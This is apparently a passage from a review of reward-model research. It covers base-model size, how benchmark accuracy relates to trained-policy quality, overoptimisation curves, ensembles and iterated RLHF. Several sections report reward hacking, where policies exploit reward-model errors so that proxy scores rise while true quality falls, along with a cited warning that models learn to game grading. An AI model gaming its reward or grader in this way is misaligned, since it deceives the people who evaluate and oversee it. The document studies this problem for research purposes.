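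From 14B to 32B, where training seems to have gone well, the gain is 1.2 points. Factuality rose by 5 points and Precise IF fell by 4, and both moved in the same direction in Ai2's comparisons. But Focus rose by 10 and Ties fell by 5, so the Focus losses and Ties gains in Ai2's runs are probably not general effects of size. The improvement in Factuality looks more dependable.

The two columns also show that a held-out test from the same dataset can miss large differences between models. The 8B and 14B Qwen3 models are 3 points apart on the Skywork pairs and 25 apart on RewardBench 2. Tests of video reward models can have the same problem. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge whether a video matches its prompt. It was right 79.0% of the time on videos from their own collection and 60.3% on videos from other generators. For physical errors and deformed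 subjects, however, it did about as well on the outside videos as on their own.

### Size in a reward model for code

In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of three sizes to recognise correct programs. In each training pair, the chosen answer passes all the tests for a programming problem, and the rejected one fails at least one test or solves a different problem. They evaluated the reward models on RM-Bench and also measured how many coding problems a policy solved when the reward model picked the best of eight attempts, and how many a policy solved after reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores. The last two results are averages over four coding benchmarks.

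| Reward model | RM-Bench | Best of 8 | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 78.8 | 38.2 | 35.4 |
| 4B | 82.9 | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| 8B | 84.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

The RM-Bench scores may be weak evidence of what the code data added. The 8B code model scores less than three points above the Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B, which got about 81.4 in the same tests. Their safety scores are almost equal, at 96.4 and 96.5, and the code model could hardly have learned to judge safety from programs. Most likely, the code models started from Skywork's reward models and kept most of what those had learned.

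Data mattered at least as much as size here too. Zhu and colleagues trained another version of the reward model on programs labeled with automatically generated tests, which miss more bugs. Policies trained with this version had solve rates 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points lower on three benchmarks, or about 2.5 points lower on average. Using the 4B reward model instead of the 8B one lowered the solve rate by 1.4 points, though that comparison used a different set of training problems.

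The gain from a larger base model also depends on the evaluation. On RM-Bench, most of the improvement comes between 1.7B and 4B, and the step to 8B adds only 1.2 points. In best-of-8, the step to 4B adds 1.7 points and the step to 8B adds 4.3. A developer who looked only at RM-Bench might stop at 4B and miss most of the best-of-8 gain.

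## Whether higher accuracy produces a better trained model

Developers build reward models to improve a policy, and some researchers think benchmark accuracy is the wrong target. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) and *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2024) reported that more accurate reward models did not necessarily train better policies. If they are right, larger base models could keep raising benchmark scores without improving the models people use.

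*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them, mainly for answers that the policy is likely to write. If those gaps are tiny, training barely changes the policy, even when the order is perfect.

### How a perfect ranking can train slowly

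Suppose a policy answers a prompt with A, B or C, each about a third of the time, and almost never with D, which is gibberish. A is the best answer, followed by B, C and D. Two reward models score them as follows:

| Answer | How often the policy writes it | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| D | Almost never | 0.00 | 0.00 |

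Reward model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly. Reward model 2 puts C above B, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

Policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO raise or lower an answer's probability depending on how far its score is above or below the policy's average. With reward model 1, the average is 0.99, so A is only 0.01 above it. With reward model 2, the average is 0.63, so A is 0.37 above it and the push toward the best answer is about 37 times as strong. The mistake about B and C does little harm, because both become less likely as A becomes more likely.

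Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's average score:

variance = E[(r(x, y) − average r)²], with answers y drawn from the policy

In the example, the reward variance is about 0.00007 for reward model 1 and 0.069 for reward model 2. The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), so reward model 1's thousandfold lower variance makes this minimum about ten times as long. Its variance is lower because almost all of its range separates the gibberish from everything else, not because its scale is smaller, since both models' scores run from 0 to 1.

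Reward model 1 would work well with a weaker policy. If the policy wrote A half the time and D the other half, both reward models would have a variance of 0.25. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that different policies can need different reward models. A benchmark that scores reward models without reference to a policy cannot capture this.

The proofs simplify real training by using exact gradients, which developers can only estimate from samples. The results that compare reward models also assume a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. In addition, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which in the example would scale up reward model 1's small gaps to a normal size. Still, Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, including some with GRPO, support the theory. They also found that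 training with a higher-variance reward model could produce a better policy than training with the true reward.

Accuracy still matters in this account, because a policy that maximises inaccurate scores may not improve. It should matter more in best-of-N than in reinforcement learning, since reward model 1 would always pick A from a list of candidates, however small the gaps between their scores.

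### Nine policies and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested their PPE benchmark against the results of training. They took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO. Llama generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model ranked them. The top-ranked answer became the chosen answer, and the rejected answer came from a random position in the ranking, with the same random draws used for all nine reward models. The training sets therefore differed only in how the reward models ranked the answers.

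Users of Chatbot Arena then compared the policies over six days in September 2024, without knowing which was which.

| Reward model | Parameters | Arena score of the trained policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
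| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (the untrained policy) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst trained policies means that voters would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. The four lowest-ranked policies were no better than the untrained one. Three of the reward models used to train those four had scored between 92.0 and 93.8 on RewardBench's core sections, but their policies did worse than the one trained with ArmoRM, which had scored 90.8. Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and these results. All nine reward models were near the top of RewardBench,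 so the correlation is weak evidence about whether the benchmark separates good reward models from bad ones.

PPE's own measures correlated more strongly with the trained model's performance, at 0.77. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, and a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories was a better predictor than its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that the weakest categories matter more because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area.

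With only nine policies, though, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures and kept the ones that worked best on these same nine policies. The votes in the benchmark and the votes on the policies came from the same website, which probably also raised the correlation. Even so, there were exceptions, such as OffsetBias, which had the second-lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on human votes, at 59.1%, but trained the fourth-best policy.

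### What RewardBench 2 predicts

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in best-of-N and PPO. For best-of-N, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its selected answers was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain, and Math predicted results on maths and coding tests well. Focus and Ties were less predictive because none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

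Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers. When they tried stronger models, more of the 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one the reward model picked. A developer with a strong policy should therefore expect a correlation below 0.87, at least on tests this easy.

For PPO, they used 17 of their own reward models to train the same Tulu 3 8B SFT policy, with prompts from the Tulu preference mixture. The policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training. The last column shows the average after training, using the best checkpoint from each run.

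| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu 3 8B, trained on Tulu pairs with or without Skywork pairs | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B, trained only on Skywork pairs | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu 3 8B, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

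The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5. Malik and colleagues note that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also found that reward models with different benchmark accuracies did about equally well in PPO.

Better reward models could still be useful despite this plateau. All nine policies ended close to the 60.3 that DPO reached from the same starting point with the same preference data. The policy, the prompts or the nine tests may have limited the scores, in which case no reward model could have shown much of an advantage.

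The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but did worse in PPO than all the other working reward models. One of them improved the policy by only 0.4 points. A reward model trained on flipped labels, with a RewardBench 2 score of 41.4, did as well as the best of the three. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in lineage, meaning the reward model and the policy come from different post-trained models. The mismatch can be small, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model. They repeated these runs with a lower KL penalty, and the gap remained.

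Mismatched prompts also hurt PPO's results, though less. The two reward models trained only on Skywork pairs were built on the right model, but their training data lacked the kind of prompts PPO used.

The best-of-16 results make the lineage effect more puzzling. The same three reward models were the best at picking from 16 answers by this policy, so they could judge its starting answers well. The trouble must have come from something that best-of-N doesn't test, such as how they scored new kinds of answers that appeared during training, or how far apart their scores were. Low reward variance and overoptimisation are both consistent with this.

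Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about 0.7. Without the three models trained on flipped labels, it is about −0.7, because the Llama-based models score highest on the benchmark and lowest in PPO. The correlation with best-of-16 results falls from about 0.9 to about 0.7 when the same three models are excluded. RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench show the same general pattern. A developer who picked the model with the top RewardBench score would have chosen one of the three Llama-based models.

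Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model. For the view that scaling base models is enough, this means that a stronger base model from another developer may be of little use in PPO, even if it makes a more accurate reward model. However, the lineage effect may not extend to all kinds of reward model. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Nano policy with a judge built on Qwen3, a different model family.

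### Judges that are more accurate but train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues made a similar comparison for generative judges in October 2026, using short stories. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Qwen3 32B to predict which of two human-written stories had received more Reddit votes, using 21,000 pairs. This "gold" judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs and served as the standard of quality from then on.
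2. The gold judge labelled about 22,000 more pairs, which they used to train smaller Qwen3 judges of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained an answer-only judge with supervised fine-tuning and a thinking judge with GRPO.
3. Each judge then trained a Qwen3 policy of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with online DPO, in which the training pairs come from the current policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and the policy learned to favour the winner. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the pair was dropped.
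4. Every 10 steps, over about 460 steps, they saved a sample of the policy's stories. The gold judge compared samples from different runs and stages, and its verdicts gave each sample an Elo rating. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%.

The thinking judges agreed with the gold judge's labels more often at every size. But the answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings where Raychev and colleagues compared the two:

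| Policy | Judge | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy at its peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 67%. The interval lies entirely above zero in five of the eight settings. These intervals account only for the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons. Each setting had a single training run per judge, so chance in training could account for some of the differences.

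Policies trained by thinking judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4B policy and a 4B thinking judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. Larger policies peaked sooner with a 4B thinking judge, at around step 130 for the 8B policy and step 320 for the 4B policy, perhaps because stronger policies find a judge's weaknesses faster.

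Higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy, even among versions of the same judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B thinking judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version saved after 250 steps agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time and the version saved after 300 steps 82.3%, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

One reason this can happen is that two equally accurate judges can make different mistakes. A wrong verdict on a pair that strongly affects the policy's weights does more damage than one on a pair that hardly changes them. The policy also learns only from pairs on which the judge's two verdicts don't cancel out, so the choice of judge affects both which pairs the policy learns from and how they are labeled. Raychev and colleagues proposed this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

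The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the thinking and answer-only judges were also trained with different methods. The gold judge may matter even more, because it is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and may favor the same stories as the answer-only judges. High ratings also did not guarantee varied writing. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with the answer-only judge began with the same line when that policy was at its peak.

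Raychev and colleagues checked part of the result with another judge, Qwen3-235B, which compared 80 pairs of stories from the policies at their peaks. It chose the story from the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 pairs, or 52.5%. The gold judge's Elo gaps for the same two settings (a 4B policy with 4B and 14B judges) would imply about 60 wins. The second judge used a different rubric and compared each pair only once, but the shortfall suggests that much of the advantage reflects the gold judge's particular preferences. The result is decent evidence that accuracy on fixed pairs can mislead a developer about training, but much weaker evidence that answer-only judges lead to better stories.

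### Larger judges for the same policy

If benchmark accuracy is an unreliable guide, it may not show whether a larger reward model is worth using. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, larger reward models did not clearly train better policies. The 340B reward model trained the lowest-rated policy, though that policy's rating was within the margin of error of the three above it. Athene's 70B version did 7 points better than its 8B version, also within the margin of error, and InternLM2's 20B version did 31 points worse than its 7B version.

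Raychev and colleagues found that larger judges produced clearly better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. They scored each run by the average rating of its five best samples. With a 4B policy and an answer-only judge, runs scored 1,467 with a 4B judge, 1,513 with an 8B judge and 1,630 with a 14B judge. Enlarging the policy to 8B and keeping the 4B judge gave 1,645, so moving to a 14B judge helped about as much as doubling the size of the policy. The larger judge would appeal to a developer because users only have to run the policy. A line fitted to all the answer-only runs rises 136 points for each doubling of the judge's size.

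The gains were less regular for thinking judges, and the 8B judge slightly outperformed the 14B one (1,488 against 1,437). The gold judge's possible bias matters less when comparing answer-only judges of different sizes, since they all share its format. But larger Qwen3 judges may also be better at reproducing the preferences of an even larger Qwen3 model without being better at judging stories.

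In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained AutoTool, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and decides whether to zoom in. Part of its reward depends on whether its answer is correct. A program first checks for an exact match with the known answer. If there is none, a Qwen 2.5 judge decides whether the two answers mean the same thing, as with "tan" and "The countertop is tan". Ma and colleagues repeated the training with four sizes of judge, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The scores are the trained models' accuracies on three tests that require attention to small details in large images.

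| Judge | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.6 | 63.0 | 69.1 |
| 7B | 73.1 | 68.0 | 80.1 |
| 14B | 75.1 | 72.1 | 85.9 |
| 32B | 76.0 | 73.3 | 88.0 |
| 72B | 76.9 | 74.0 | 90.1 |

Every increase in judge size improved all three scores. The average gain from 7B to 72B is 6.6 points, and 4.0 of those come from the step from 7B to 14B. Ma and colleagues think smaller judges give noisier rewards, which make it harder for the policy to distinguish slightly different answers. It is a little surprising that size matters this much for such a simple comparison, and several runs per judge would make the results more convincing.

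This experiment provides little evidence about preferences, because the judge always sees the correct answer and never has to solve the problem itself or decide which of two stories is better. The experiment does show that a larger model can improve training by making fewer mistakes on a well-defined task.

One likely reason these two experiments favour larger models, while Frick and colleagues' does not, is that the two varied fewer things at once. Raychev and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues, each used judges from one model family, with the same training or prompt at every size, and their policies came from related Qwen models. The nine reward models in Frick and colleagues' test came from several developers and differed in base model, preference data and training recipe. Controlled series of scalar reward models, such as CodeScaler and POLAR, also tend to favour larger models, though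 sometimes only slightly.

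## Whether larger reward models withstand stronger optimisation

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training shifts the policy toward whatever answers the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates. Suppose one in every 1,000 of a policy's answers is bad but gets the highest possible score by mistake. Such answers would hardly affect a benchmark result. They would be selected on only 1.6% of prompts in best-of-16, but on 63% in best-of-1,000. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise describes how a reward model that is accurate on a policy's typical answers can still choose badly in best-of-N when N is large, because the winning answer is no longer typical.

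*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback, warned in November 2026 that training rewards high scores rather than actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading, which he considers a safety problem. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks better graders will help only for the next few model generations.

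A larger reward model could help by overrating fewer answers, or by overrating only answers that a policy is slow to find.

### The gold-model experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take far too many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard instead of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

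The proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The table shows the answers that scored highest under a 12-million-parameter proxy for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| N | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
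| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Results for single questions are noisy, and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge in the last row. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from its labels, which may themselves differ from what people want.

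### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original. For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d is about 2.4 at N = 1,000 and 3.2 at N = 60,000. The gain in gold score followed

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

where α reflects how quickly the gold score rises at first and β how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

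As a made-up example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-N peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, with a gain of 1.25. If a better proxy lowers β to 0.15, the peak moves to d = 3.3, or about 180,000 samples, and the gain rises to 1.67. This modest fall in β lets a developer optimise much harder before the gain starts to shrink, but reaching the higher peak takes about 130 times as many samples.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

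β fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the proxy's parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size. A larger reward model therefore made little difference early in training. Its main benefit was that the policy could be optimised further before the gold score fell, but no proxy was large enough to prevent the fall.

For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse on unfamiliar answers. Random noise can't explain a fall, because if the proxy's score were true quality plus independent noise of equal variance (both normally distributed), the gold score would keep rising at half the proxy's rate. Errors could get worse if, for example, longer answers were always better in the training pairs, so that the proxy kept rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to errors of this kind, and interpret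 its decline with size as a sign that larger reward models generalise more robustly.

### What else moved the peak

More preference pairs also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed no neat formula. Below about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size were close to guessing, and the larger ones did not get past this point much earlier. Repeating the data didn't help either. Four passes over 2,000 pairs left the validation loss at 0.684, against 0.686 after one pass and 0.655 with 8,000 different pairs. (Guessing gives 0.693.)

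Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxy reward models with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whether the low loss comes from model size or from data. If that is right, a larger model is no more robust than a smaller one trained on enough data to reach the same loss, and a developer can choose whichever costs less.

Policy size mattered less than expected. A 6B policy gained less than a 1.2B one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The review *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this finding rests on only two policy sizes. In the short-story experiment by Raychev and colleagues, larger policies did peak sooner under a thinking judge.

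A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though this may depend on the training settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows why a weak penalty is risky. Under the optimal-policy formula that DPO is also based on, overrating an answer by 1 point makes it e^(1/λ) times too likely relative to correctly scored answers, where λ is the weight of the penalty. That is a factor of 2.7 when λ is 1, 148 when λ is 0.2, and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. Reducing the reward model's errors therefore matters more the harder a developer optimises.

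The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. In the same line of work, a 6.9B model overoptimised less than a 1B model.

All of these models are small by current standards, and larger ones are hard to test with this method because the gold model has to be clearly better than the proxy. Nobody can use this design on the strongest reward models available. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can.

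### How much gain M comparisons can support

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by three MIT researchers, takes up the question that Gao and colleagues left unsettled, which is how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Their model has a large pool of possible answers. Each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the pool suits any given prompt. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the policy move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, then

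average gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Apart from constants, the most a policy can gain grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. The proof establishes the two limits separately:

- The KL budget. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards, so its average gain is zero. A standard inequality then limits any policy within K of it to a gain of K/t + tσ²/2, for every positive t. The tightest choice is t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K).
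- The data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and they carry no information about any others, so choosing an answer outside this set gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than to pick the best of the roughly 2pM compared answers that suit the prompt. The best of n independent normal draws lies, on average, at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean, which gives the second limit.

The researchers also prove that a developer can get within a constant factor of the bound by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers.

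Adding data brings improvement slowly because of the logarithm. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 2.53 to 3.55, or about 40%, and another 40% would take roughly 60 billion comparisons. The best amount of optimisation, K, also grows slowly. It is about log(pM), which rises by 6.2 over the same range. In best-of-N, this means that N should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

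### The test with a 70B gold model

To test the law, the team used a 70B reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, starting from Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They applied best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. They also tried reweighting the same answers to imitate ideal reinforcement learning, and training on random labels that disagreed with the gold model on about a third of the pairs.

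For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(log M) curve explained at least 94.7% in every setting, so the slow growth looks well supported over this range. The exact form is less certain, since for the 0.6B proxy log M explained 99.0% with clean labels and did slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels. The curves also include a fitted starting level, so the measured gains need not rise by exactly 40%.

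The design raises another doubt because the curve combines the effects of more comparisons, more varied prompts and longer training. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000 prompts. Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed only one step.

The bound contains no term for model size because it applies to any way of using the comparisons. Under its assumption of independent rewards, no base model can raise the ceiling once data are the limit. But that assumption rules out the main thing a good base model contributes, the ability to infer from some answers how good similar ones are. The experiment depended on this ability, since none of the test prompts appeared in the training data.

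The close fits at 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B show that the growth has the same shape at each size. They don't show how high each curve lies, which a developer choosing a base model needs to know. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, larger proxies trained on the same 90,000 comparisons reached higher gold scores. Together, the results suggest that a larger model raises the whole curve but leaves its slow growth unchanged. Human labels, actual policy training and comparisons chosen as training proceeds remain for future work. The last of these matters in practice because pipelines such as Skywork's search for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong, whereas the theorem assumes that developers choose pairs without knowledge of the rewards.

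### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they won't all overrate the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. They tried three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement.

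Suppose the five models score one answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all score another answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 2.0 against 1.5, because of a single outlier. But its lowest score is 1, and its variance is 4, so subtracting half the variance from its average leaves 0. The second answer scores 1.5 under both of these cautious methods, so both choose it.

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment with a 7B gold model and a quarter of the preference pairs mislabelled. In best-of-N with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold score over a single model by about 75% with these noisy labels and about 30% with clean ones. The two cautious ensemble methods showed no overoptimisation even at N = 12,500. In PPO, they reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without visibly reducing performance. A single reward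 model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's gains.

Larger reward models also helped, and combining them with ensembling helped more than either did alone. Ensembles still improved results with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, about the size of the policy. Four or five members were enough, and fine-tuning a few copies takes much less compute than pretraining a larger model.

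But these ensembles shared a pretrained model, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this limits their value. They pretrained T5 language models from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. Reward models of the same size were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but two with different pretraining seeds chose different winners in best-of-16 more than half the time, at every size. Reward models also gave much lower scores to answers chosen by a model from a different pretraining run, and this gap did not disappear with scale.

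When single 3B reward models were used for best-of-N selection of summaries, the selected summaries beat the original policy's output 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds reached 87.3%, and one with different pretraining seeds reached 90%. Even the pretraining-seed ensemble did not stop overoptimisation, because all its members overrated some of the same features, such as list formatting. A larger T5 model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons. A separate PaLM 2 judge, which had not seen those data, detected more overoptimisation in reinforcement learning.

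Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy's expected true reward approaches what it would get from the average of all possible members. The gap shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so going from 5 members to 20 halves the gap caused by random differences between members but does not reduce the errors they share.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) mixed models from different developers, averaging the verdicts of a Qwen3, a Llama, a SmolLM and a Mistral model to train a policy on school maths problems. Accuracy improved at first, but in long training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. This is stronger evidence than a gold-model experiment, because the problems have known answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier studies that using different seeds or models does not guarantee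 different errors on the answers a policy ends up writing.

*From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts from each score an estimate of how unusual the answer is for the policy, instead of penalising disagreement between reward models. This could catch errors that all the reward models share, but only if bad answers look unusual and good ones don't.

### Refreshing the preference data

Another remedy is to collect new labels on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the policy. A reward model trained on the original policy's answers has had few very good examples to learn from, so its high scores are the least reliable. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, traces the practice to early work at OpenAI and Anthropic and calls it effective but expensive and slow.

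Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of renewing the reward model during optimisation. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score is β × d × log k higher than with a single stage. Going from one stage to four therefore adds as much as going from four to sixteen. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up.

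In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, small reward models and a 7B gold model. With the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. Training each reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best, partly because pooling provided more pairs. But training on only the latest round, with no more pairs than at the start, also prevented the collapse, so fresh answers help even without a larger dataset.

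Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was safest, because a policy that had badly overoptimised rarely recovered, even with a better reward model.

Reward models with 160 million parameters consistently did better than those with 70 million. The difference was largest when Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds into an ensemble. At the larger size, the ensemble did almost as well as pooling the data. Size and the other remedies therefore seem to reinforce each other, at least among models this small.

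## Errors that larger base models do not remove

Training pushes a policy toward answers that its reward model overrates, so it matters which of the reward model's errors a larger base model would remove. Scale should help when the reward model lacks an ability, such as following a proof. It helps less when the preference labels reward the wrong thing or omit information the model needs, or when the base model has its own biases.

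Wrong labels cause lasting errors when they follow a pattern the model can learn. Suppose 20% of the labels in a dataset are wrong. If the mistakes are random, the labels still favour the better answer in about 80% of similar pairs, and a capable model with enough data can learn to rank nearly all of them correctly. But if the mistakes all fall on one recognisable kind of pair, such as those in which the worse answer is longer, the model learns to repeat them.

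### Values that come with the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and some on Google's Gemma. They gave each one 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing (such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half for the worst, and had it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. They then compared how the models ranked words from lists that psychologists use, including words about agency ("success", "skills") and communion ("love", "friends").

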